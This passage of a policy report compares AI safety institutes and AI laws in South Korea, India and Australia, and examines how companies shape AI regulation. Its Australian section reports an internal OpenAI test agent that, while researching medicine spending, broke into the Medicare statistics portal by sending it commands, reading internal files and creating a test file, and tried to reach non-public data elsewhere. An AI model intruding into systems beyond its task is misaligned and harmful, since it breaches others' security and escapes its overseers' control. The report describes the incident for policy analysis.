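South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. On 26 December, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* translates as the AI Framework Act. The law came into force on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree containing the government's detailed rules for applying it. The president had signed the decree the day before.

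Article 12 of the Act concerns the institute, according to the table of contents published by the KLRI, a state institute for legal research. South Korea's institute therefore has a basis in statute, unlike its British and American counterparts. It oversees assessments of safety and trustworthiness, and in October 2026 *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) described it as building a national system for evaluating AI. But the Ministry of Science and ICT has the legal powers to inspect companies and give them orders. This division of labour is sensible because the institute can concentrate on testing while the ministry, which can order companies to stop, deals with any that refuse to cooperate with the government.

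The Act places duties on three kinds of AI:

- **High-impact AI** can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The Act lists ten areas, including healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and lending, and criminal investigations. Companies must tell users that a service uses AI, manage its risks, protect users and provide human oversight.
- **Generative AI** produces text, images, sound or video. Companies have to tell users about it and label what it produces, with clearer labels for realistic fakes.
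- **High-performance AI** is the Act's closest equivalent to a frontier model. Developers must identify, assess and reduce its risks and monitor it continuously.

According to *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026), a model falls into the third group only if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, it uses the most advanced technology, and it threatens serious harm to basic rights. The computing threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's.

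In January 2026 the government believed that no model in the world met these conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The computing power threshold is unlikely to be the only reason, since California put the same threshold in a law meant for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The other two conditions probably exclude most models, and they leave the ministry a lot of discretion. A developer can add up the computing power its model used, but it cannot calculate whether the model threatens basic rights.

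South Korea's safety requirements for frontier AI took effect after the EU's, which had applied since August 2025, and three weeks after California's. The Korea Herald's description of South Korea as the first country to set such requirements is therefore true only if the EU and California are excluded. If the ministry was right about existing models, South Korea's requirements did not apply to anyone when they took effect.

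The government also interpreted high-impact AI narrowly. In January it said that no service in the country belonged to this category, though highly automated cars might later. But the Act lets the government add areas by decree (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*), so it could extend these duties without a new law.

### Fines and orders

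The maximum fine is 30 million won, or a little over $20,000. California can fine a company about fifty times as much for a single violation of its law on frontier models. The Korea Herald reported that the ministry would fine companies only for ignoring an order to correct a problem. The law firm Cooley (2026) says companies can also be fined for failing to tell users about AI, refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a representative in South Korea. Cooley is probably describing what the law allows, and the newspaper how officials planned to enforce it.

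South Korea requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative who is legally responsible for answering the government's questions. This requirement deals with a problem that Japan's law leaves open. According to the US Commerce Department's trade website, it covers companies with, for example, at least a million daily users in South Korea or annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million). The large American developers easily exceed the revenue threshold.

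A $20,000 fine would not change any large developer's plans. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is much more serious, because the company would lose its Korean customers while the order lasted. This makes the Act stronger than the small fine suggests, provided the ministry is willing to suspend a popular product.

### What industry asked for and what it got

South Korea wants to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, alongside the United States and China. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who used to run AI research at LG, called the country's AI Act a foundation for that ambition. Many start-ups were less enthusiastic. Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance described "a bit of resentment" and asked, "why do we have to be the first to do this?" (The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*).

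Critics of the Act wanted changes to both the statute and the decree. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked the National Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system and remove "blunt regulatory triggers" (*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, 2025). Others called on the ministry to suspend the duties altogether. In December 2025 the ministry refused and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025).

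The refusal is evidence that industry did not simply dictate the outcome, but the first draft was already mild. Presenting it in September 2025, the ministry spoke of "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before any fines (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). Companies therefore had the main concession before the formal consultation on the decree began, so the small number of changes afterwards is a poor measure of their influence.

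IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concluded that the decree had neutralised the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quoted ministry documents describing the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". This is more revealing than the critics' complaints because it is the ministry's own description. Officials kept the duties in the law while promising companies roughly the relief a moratorium would have given.

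During the grace period of at least a year, the ministry mainly gives advice. It investigates and imposes fines only in exceptional circumstances, according to Chambers. The ministry may extend the period, depending on international standards and the market.

At least one large company approves of this arrangement. In October 2026 Frederico Costa, who leads AI policy for Amazon Web Services in the region, said that giving guidance before enforcing the rules was the right order, and that he often cited South Korea to other governments (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). He was praising a year when the state had barely enforced anything, so his comments do not show that companies will accept the rules once the state enforces them.

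### The first year of the Act

By late September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries. Of these, 212 concerned transparency and 117 concerned high-impact AI, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Labelling caused the most trouble. A company can choose a label that only machines can read, but it must then tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complained that this made the machine-readable label almost pointless. Some lawyers thought the duty should fall on the companies that build the models, since they are technically better able to add such labels.

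The meaning of a "serious effect" on people's lives or rights was also unclear. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, argued that the term is too subjective and should be defined in binding law instead of a ministerial notice. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their service is high-impact, but can ask the ministry to confirm it. Only about ten had asked by mid-September, Seoul Shinmun reported. This may be because few services are close to qualifying as high-impact, or because companies see no reason to seek an official ruling while the fines are suspended.

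These difficulties give the companies a fair argument for some delay, because companies learn little from being fined for misreading an unclear rule. But the difficulties mostly concern labels, job applications and similar products. The government could delay enforcement in those areas and still enforce the safety duties for the most advanced models.

Members of the National Assembly have proposed both stricter and looser rules. They introduced nine amendment bills in about six weeks from late June (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from the conservative Kim Sung-won, would let the government designate and manage models that endanger national security. He and his co-sponsors thought the existing law did too little about such models. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would exempt simple photo editing, such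 as colour correction, from labelling.

The amendments approved by October mostly promoted AI. Those in force since 21 July ask public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and support people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily. The cabinet approved another amendment on 13 October. From April 2027, it will require publicly funded projects to share their training data (Newspim).

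In September, Bae rejected American developers' calls to slow AI down. He said South Korea was in no position to do so and argued for developing AI quickly but responsibly. His ministry was then revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, aiming to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. If the guidelines are late, companies will have a good reason to ask for an extension.

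In November the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted a framework for future laws. The committee prefers amending the Basic Act or other existing laws to passing new ones, but promises an immediate response where there is a confirmed danger to life or basic rights and a clear gap in the law (OhmyNews). By then, members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI. The committee's staff sorted 274 of them into four groups; 15 were about safety and trust, and 157 were about developing AI or spreading its use.

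South Korea shows that a government bent on growth can pass binding AI rules and refuse to withdraw them when companies object. Whether growth and binding rules can coexist once the rules burden companies has not yet been tested. The state has hardly enforced the Act, the fines are tiny, and the safety duties applied to no known model when they took effect. How well Korean AI companies do in a given year would therefore not show whether the rules harm them. The first evidence will come when the ministry orders a large company to change or suspend a service that people want.

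### India's guidelines

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. A central hub distributes the institute's projects among universities and other research bodies. This arrangement is cheap and uses existing expertise around the country, but it is less suited to fast, secret pre-deployment evaluations like Britain's. In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute listed ten members of the international network, and India was not among them.

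The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. Under one of their principles, "innovation over restraint", responsible innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal. Read literally, this only breaks ties, so an official who thought a product's dangers outweighed its benefits could still oppose it. But when a new model's dangers are uncertain, as they usually are, the principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait. The guidelines are not binding, rely mainly on existing laws, and do not call for a separate AI law at this stage.

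India hosted the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused on development and on spreading the benefits of AI to more countries, with much less attention to the catastrophic risks that had dominated the first summit in 2023. This priority is understandable for a country with few frontier developers and hundreds of millions of people who could gain from better public services. It also means that India depends on other countries' testers to find out whether the models its people use are dangerous.

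The answers to the four questions for the three countries are as follows:

| Question | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the government told the institute to do? | Study evaluation methods, advise companies and, since July 2026, greatly expand its capabilities | Oversee safety assessments and build a national evaluation system | Coordinate safety research across universities and other bodies |
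| What can it compel? | Nothing | Nothing itself, but the ministry can inspect companies, suspend services and impose fines | Nothing |
| What became of binding rules? | A duty to cooperate without penalties, because Japan was behind in AI | Duties in force since January 2026, with most enforcement suspended to give companies time to adapt | No separate AI law, because the government prefers existing laws and guidelines |
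| What did developers ask for and get? | Their requests are unclear, but they got a law that costs them little | Some in industry wanted the duties suspended and got a suspension of fines instead | Their requests are unclear, but they got no new AI law |

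## Australia's institute and the mandatory guardrails it dropped

Australia proposed binding AI rules in September 2024, set them aside in December 2025 and promised a different set in November 2026. Labor governed throughout under Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, so a change of party cannot explain either reversal. A week before it set the first rules aside, the government announced a safety institute with no power over developers.

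### The ten guardrails

Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, released the proposal on 5 September 2024. He said people wanted "to know there are protections in place if things go off the rails" (ADM+S, *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*). An earlier consultation had found broad agreement that voluntary commitments by companies would not prevent harm. On the same day, the government published a voluntary standard that closely matched the proposed rules so that companies could start preparing (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*).

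The proposal, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), would have required organisations to do ten things:

1. Publish a process that shows who is accountable for an AI system and how the organisation will comply.
2. Identify and reduce the system's risks.
3. Secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test it before release and monitor it afterwards.
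5. Make sure that people can oversee it and step in.
6. Tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or produces what they see.
7. Give people a way to challenge its decisions.
8. Share information about its data and risks with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records and show them to the authorities on request.
10. Assess and certify that the system complies before putting it on the market.

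The duties would have fallen on developers, who build or train a system, and on deployers, who use one to provide a product or service. For example, a bank using a lending model would have handled customers' complaints, while the model's developer would have documented how it was trained. The tenth guardrail was weaker than it sounds because the department had not decided whether developers could assess themselves or would need an outside assessor.

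The rules covered AI in "high-risk settings". The department proposed to judge risk by the possible effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, and on groups and society. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms probably would not.

The department also wanted to cover every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all the uses of one. Unlike the EU, Australia proposed no computing threshold for its strictest duties, so a small model could have needed the same certificate as the largest. The department did ask whether some models should face fewer duties.

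It offered three legal routes:

- **Existing laws.** Each ministry would add the guardrails to the laws it already ran, on medical devices or consumer protection for instance.
- **A framework law.** One new act would define the terms and the guardrails, and existing regulators would enforce them under their own amended laws.
- **An AI act.** A single law for the whole economy would contain the guardrails and its own means of enforcement.

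The choice mattered most for frontier developers. The department noted that many Australian laws place duties on businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it. The first route, and perhaps the second, might therefore not have covered a developer that no existing regulator supervised.

The proposal also argued that Australia would be acting in line with other countries, citing Britain's planned AI bill and President Biden's executive order. Neither lasted, so this argument soon became much weaker.

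### The responses

The consultation closed on 4 October, and the department had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the proposal thoughtfully prepared. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), by thirteen academics, agreed with the government that existing laws and the systems for enforcing them were not fit for purpose.

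The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* was more reserved. It made no recommendations but asked for clarity on several points, starting with the definition of high-risk AI. This was a good question, because a rule covering all general-purpose models depends heavily on what counts as a general-purpose model. Three submissions out of 275 are too few to show where the balance of opinion lay.

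### The Productivity Commission's advice

In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, recommended pausing the guardrails. The report came out shortly before the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, held a round table on the economy, according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*.

The Commission wanted the government to first review existing laws for gaps, then try to close any it found with rules that applied regardless of the technology a company used. techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* explains that the guardrails would remain available only for harms that neither step could address.

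The reasoning was that badly designed rules could stop businesses from developing and adopting AI, which the Commission expected to add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade (*AI Could Boost the Economy by Billions If Not Hindered by Laws*). This argument is persuasive for ordinary products that existing laws cover, such as recruitment software under discrimination law.

As in Britain, the argument is less persuasive for frontier developers. The department had already identified a gap there in 2024, and had also warned that existing laws mostly act after harm has occurred. A further review might have measured the gap better, but a pause left it open.

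The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) objected that delaying safeguards could expose people and institutions to significant harm. The media workers' union, MEAA, doubted in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) that higher productivity still reliably raises workers' wages.

The Commission kept its position in its final report, recommending AI-specific rules only where a review of the gaps had proved they were needed (Dawson and Amir, 2026, *Harnessing data and digital technology*). The government had already taken this advice when it released the report on 19 December.

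### The institute and the National AI Plan

On 25 November 2025 Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, announced that Australia would have an AI Safety Institute by early 2026. The announcement coincided with an event held by the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, according to a briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law. The department blacked out parts of the briefing as internal advice, so the ministers' private reasons are hard to check.

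Ayres (2025) said publicly that AI could revitalise industry and boost productivity if people adopted it properly and safely, and that the institute would strengthen public confidence. The government had made nearly the same argument for the guardrails, which it expected to build trust and so speed up adoption. Ministers now expected the institute to achieve this without new duties on companies.

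The government pledged A$29.9 million to set up the institute, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. That is about US$21 million, or roughly a quarter of what UK AISI spends in a year. The institute is part of the industry department, which also promotes AI. It had opened by July 2026, when ministers referred to its "recent establishment".

Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three goals: to analyse and test new models and applications, to support regulators and agencies in responding to risks, and to shape safe development and international governance in Australia's interests. Ministers also gave it a role in making sure AI companies obey Australian law (techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*). But Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* described it as a technical and coordination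 hub, and noted that it came with no new binding obligations. The institute could tell a regulator that a company seemed to be breaking the law, but could not itself investigate or fine the company.

Williams (2025) reports in *'Bravo': Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* that many experts had campaigned for an institute for years and welcomed the decision, while the opposition complained of "mixed messages". Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions thought the institute would play an important role in holding technology companies accountable, which was optimistic given that it had no enforcement powers.

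A week later, on 2 December, the government published its National AI Plan, which did not go ahead with the guardrails. The government promised support for workers whose jobs AI affects, more investment in data centres and widely shared gains (*Australian govt releases national AI plan*). *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the safety approach as applying suitable existing laws and adding "targeted laws where needed". The government followed the Commission's interim advice without waiting for the final report, which the Commission sent to the treasurer eight days later.

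The policy lasted about seven months. In July 2026 the government announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in the prime minister's department (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*). It expected to pass the standards into law in early 2027. *Australian AI Update*, from the law firm White & Case, concluded that the government now accepted the need for purpose-built regulation. But most of the detail in the standards concerned data centres' use of electricity and water and artists' control over their work, with little on what a frontier model might do.

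### The breach of the Medicare portal

Albanese announced these standards without knowing that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government server the month before. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of a test. In the early hours of 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), it got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

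Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, partly from emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. Without an account or password, the agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through its public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

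Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's dealings with three other public bodies appeared entirely normal. However, the later timeline describes the agent trying and failing to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

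OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach itself to the notification.

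It sent the notification at 2.42 am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

### Whether the guardrails would have helped

The ninth guardrail comes closest to covering OpenAI's test. Besides keeping records, any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the Australian government. But the proposal was aimed at those developing and deploying AI "in Australia", so a foreign company could have disputed that its training runs counted. Even with full disclosure, ministers would have learned only that OpenAI was training a powerful model, and nothing about an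 agent breaking into a server.

None of the ten guardrails required a developer to tell the government that its system had caused harm. The eighth required deployers to report incidents to developers. The draft definition of a deployer included organisations that use AI internally, so OpenAI might have been both deployer and developer, and would then have had to report to itself. The fourth required testing before release, and OpenAI was doing that testing when the breach happened.

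So dropping the guardrails as they were drafted did not cause the delay. The better criticism is that ministers stopped work on a law for developers when they could have added a duty to report incidents to it. The 2024 proposal even mentioned the EU's version of that duty.

The institute could do little either. No law required OpenAI to inform the institute, and OpenAI wrote to Services Australia instead. Testing models before public release would not have revealed what an internal agent did in June. Once officials had told the institute about the incident, it could analyse what happened and advise them, but it could not demand OpenAI's records.

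A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by less than half. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, as New York's law will require for serious incidents, the government would have heard by about 14 August, 27 days sooner. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, so only better monitoring of its own agents could have shortened that period. The Australian government was mostly to blame for the nine days after the email.

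### The October hearing

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney, after Sam Altman declined to attend. Kwon apologised and admitted that the company's response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

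Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and would notify victims without waiting until it fully understood an incident. It had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This was an improvement, but it came after a public scandal, and OpenAI could abandon the practice at any time. Kwon supported mandatory reporting, which would give companies "clear expectations". Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

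### The return to binding rules

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safety duties for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. The duties are to be added to the planned standards. The same day he released a review of the Medicare incident and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The table compares the guardrails with the new duties as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes them.

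| | Guardrails, September 2024 | Frontier duties, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia |
| Security during development | Protection of the system and its data | Controls at every stage of development and deployment |
| Assessment | Certification before release, possibly by the developer itself | Independent evaluation |
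| Incident reports | From deployers to developers | From companies to the government, "rapidly" |
| Complaints by affected people | Required | Not among the listed duties |
| Enforcement | Dependent on the legal route | A new regulator with "significant penalties", advised by the institute |

The new plan covers far fewer companies but requires more of them. It would also give the institute a regulator to work with, which Britain's institute still lacks. It does less for someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system, although the government is separately considering changes to privacy and consumer law.

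The review also included a request that officials consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm. A company could commit it if it develops a model that does something harmful and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian. Australia already bans computer intrusion, but those offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in. If existing law cannot cover such a case, a specific rule would arguably pass the Productivity Commission's own test of last resort.

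The return to regulation began in July, before news of the Medicare breach broke, so the breach does more to explain what the November plan contained than why regulation returned. The public was also already wary. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

The government has not yet published a bill but expects to legislate in 2027. It still wants American developers to invest in Australia, so they will have a chance to ask for changes while officials draft the details. The announcement gave no start date, penalty amounts or threshold for coverage. It described frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. If the bill covers only models already on sale, it will exclude unreleased ones like the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

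## How far companies shape AI rules

California, the EU and South Korea softened or delayed AI rules that companies objected to. Researchers and campaigners have tried several ways to find out how much companies influenced such changes.

### What counts as regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. This would include a developer pointing out a technical mistake in a draft bill. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more narrowly, as industry influence that results in a policy against the public interest. This definition excludes bad policies that officials came up with themselves and changes that companies requested but that benefit the public.

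Governments also depend on companies for information about how models work. This dependence is risky because the companies choose what to explain, but it becomes regulatory capture only if the resulting rules serve the companies at the public's expense.

The narrower definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what is in the public interest. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm. Someone who cares most about growth may think delaying a law is good policy, even if lobbyists asked for the delay.

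Large companies may also welcome strict rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls this raising rivals' costs. But most of the experts worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed effects on competition. One of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. The frontier laws in California and New York would also do little to keep out start-ups, since they mostly exempt smaller companies.

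To tell regulatory capture from a government's own preferences, researchers can compare drafts of a law with what companies asked for. They can also examine decisions where companies and the public disagree. Decisions where companies disagree with each other are especially useful, because a government's general wish for growth does not explain why it would prefer one developer's version.

### What the experts and studies found

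Most lobbying happens in private, so Wei and colleagues asked people who see it up close. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans. Ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, five with researchers, and two with a current and a former congressional staffer. The experts most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews | Typical example |
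|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would cost America its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding university research or supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Keeping training data secret while publicising helpful uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to executives as the people who understand AI |
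| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |

Only four named donations and gifts as an important channel.

These counts show which channels the experts noticed, but are weak evidence of how many laws each one changed. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. No current employee of an AI developer took part, and some experts were recruited through personal referrals. The interviews took place before the veto of SB 1047 and Trump's return to office. Most experts did not think American AI policy had been captured at that point.

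Agenda-setting is hard to detect because it can succeed before anyone drafts a law. Some experts gave the example of companies publishing their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. California's SB 53 roughly followed this pattern. The companies' existing policies probably made the bill easier to pass, but also less demanding than the one Newsom had vetoed.

Companies also had many chances to describe the problem to Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined a Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. But Congress then passed neither the frontier AI law that some senators wanted nor the preemption of state AI laws that many companies wanted.

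*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. Others included complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency but acknowledge that their study does not measure how much of it there is. A count of news articles depends on what journalists report. One of their largest categories includes companies breaking or stretching existing copyright, privacy and labour laws, which is a different problem from companies writing the rules. Their introduction lists the delay of Britain's AI bill as an example of governments weakening rules, without showing that a developer asked for the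 delay. Their list of mechanisms helps show where to look for company influence, but it does not establish whether that influence explains any of the cases in which governments changed course.

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and critics fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason to worry. The study covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand.

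In comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information it supplies in comments alone.

Comments alone may not show a company's influence, because a company can send a short comment and make its real case at a private meeting. The study also measured what commenters supplied, not whether agencies acted on it. The earlier research it reviews is divided. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but large computer-based studies found at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain. In one study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding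 text. Agencies may cite a company's comment mainly to protect a rule in court.

### Comparing texts with what companies wanted

In Europe, campaigners have compared a proposed law directly with lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) examines the Digital Omnibus as the Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight major changes it traces closely match the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups. The eight changes concern the EU's privacy laws as well as its AI rules.

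The two groups campaign against corporate lobbying and chose which changes to compare, which may partly explain why as many as seven of the eight matched. A match also doesn't show whose request the Commission followed, because some European governments and manufacturers had also wanted the high-risk rules delayed.

Companies' influence on the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is harder to judge. Before writing it, the White House asked for suggestions. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while civil society groups stressed reducing risks and holding companies accountable. But it described the private sector as "far from monolithic". The paper came out a month before the plan, so it doesn't show whose suggestions the plan adopted.

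Fortune (2025) reported that, the day before the plan's release, 95 groups, including unions and privacy advocates, signed a resolution against what they considered an industry-driven policy. Amba Kak, one of the organisers, expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". The plan did call for fewer regulations, but the policy did not begin with OpenAI's proposals, because the company submitted them a month after JD Vance's Paris speech.

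The administration may not have needed much persuading. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was a venture capitalist who compared trying to stop technology to ordering the tides to stop. Wei and colleagues call it cultural capture when officials share the industry's assumptions or background. This is hard to test for, because an official who formed these views through a career in investment behaves much like one who formed them by studying the evidence.

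The best-documented case of a company changing draft AI rules is California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener weakened partly as Anthropic had asked. But Anthropic made its requests and gave its reasons in a published letter, and the bill still required audits, so this looks more like persuasion or ordinary bargaining than capture.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that 1,672 lobbyists worked on AI in Washington at the end of 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. Not all of them work for developers. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, was among the leading lobbying organisations. Disputes over data centres and electricity explain part of the growth. Industry employed 85% of AI lobbyists in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues.

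Eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first part of 2025, according to figures from the nonprofit Issue One cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights amid regulatory rollback*. Meta alone spent $13.8 million and had 86 lobbyists. OpenAI spent 44% more than in the same period a year earlier, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, spent 388% more.

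The EU requires companies and groups that lobby to declare their spending in a public register. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the digital industry's total as €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees noted that 77% of the registered meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry.

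Spending totals are a poor measure of lobbying success. Companies lobby hardest when a law threatens them, so a large budget may mean they are losing. Most totals also cover everything a company lobbies about, including tax, privacy and competition law. They mostly leave out the dinners and personal friendships that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

Lists of meetings have the same weakness. British departments regularly publish ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but the entries give little detail about what anyone asked for. A list would show that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met three powerful companies in 2023, but not that the government then set up an institute to test their models.

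Companies can also put pressure on politicians through campaign money. Birhane and colleagues describe a new super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and it pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. According to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, when Andreessen Horowitz said in 2023 that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy", many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

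The Democratic victory in the November 2026 midterms was a setback for supporters of broad preemption, but it doesn't show that political committees wasted their money. A committee can help its preferred candidates in individual races while the national mood decides who controls Congress. Its win rate is also weak evidence of its influence, since committees often back candidates who were going to win anyway. The threat of spending could also make a politician drop a bill before a committee spends anything.

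Elon Musk gave about $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues, and the Justice Department has since backed his AI company in lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota. The Colorado case fits Trump's general campaign against state AI laws. Favouritism is a more plausible explanation in the Minnesota case, which concerns a ban on tools for making nude images, but it is unproven because the department may have objected to the ban on free speech grounds.

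### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

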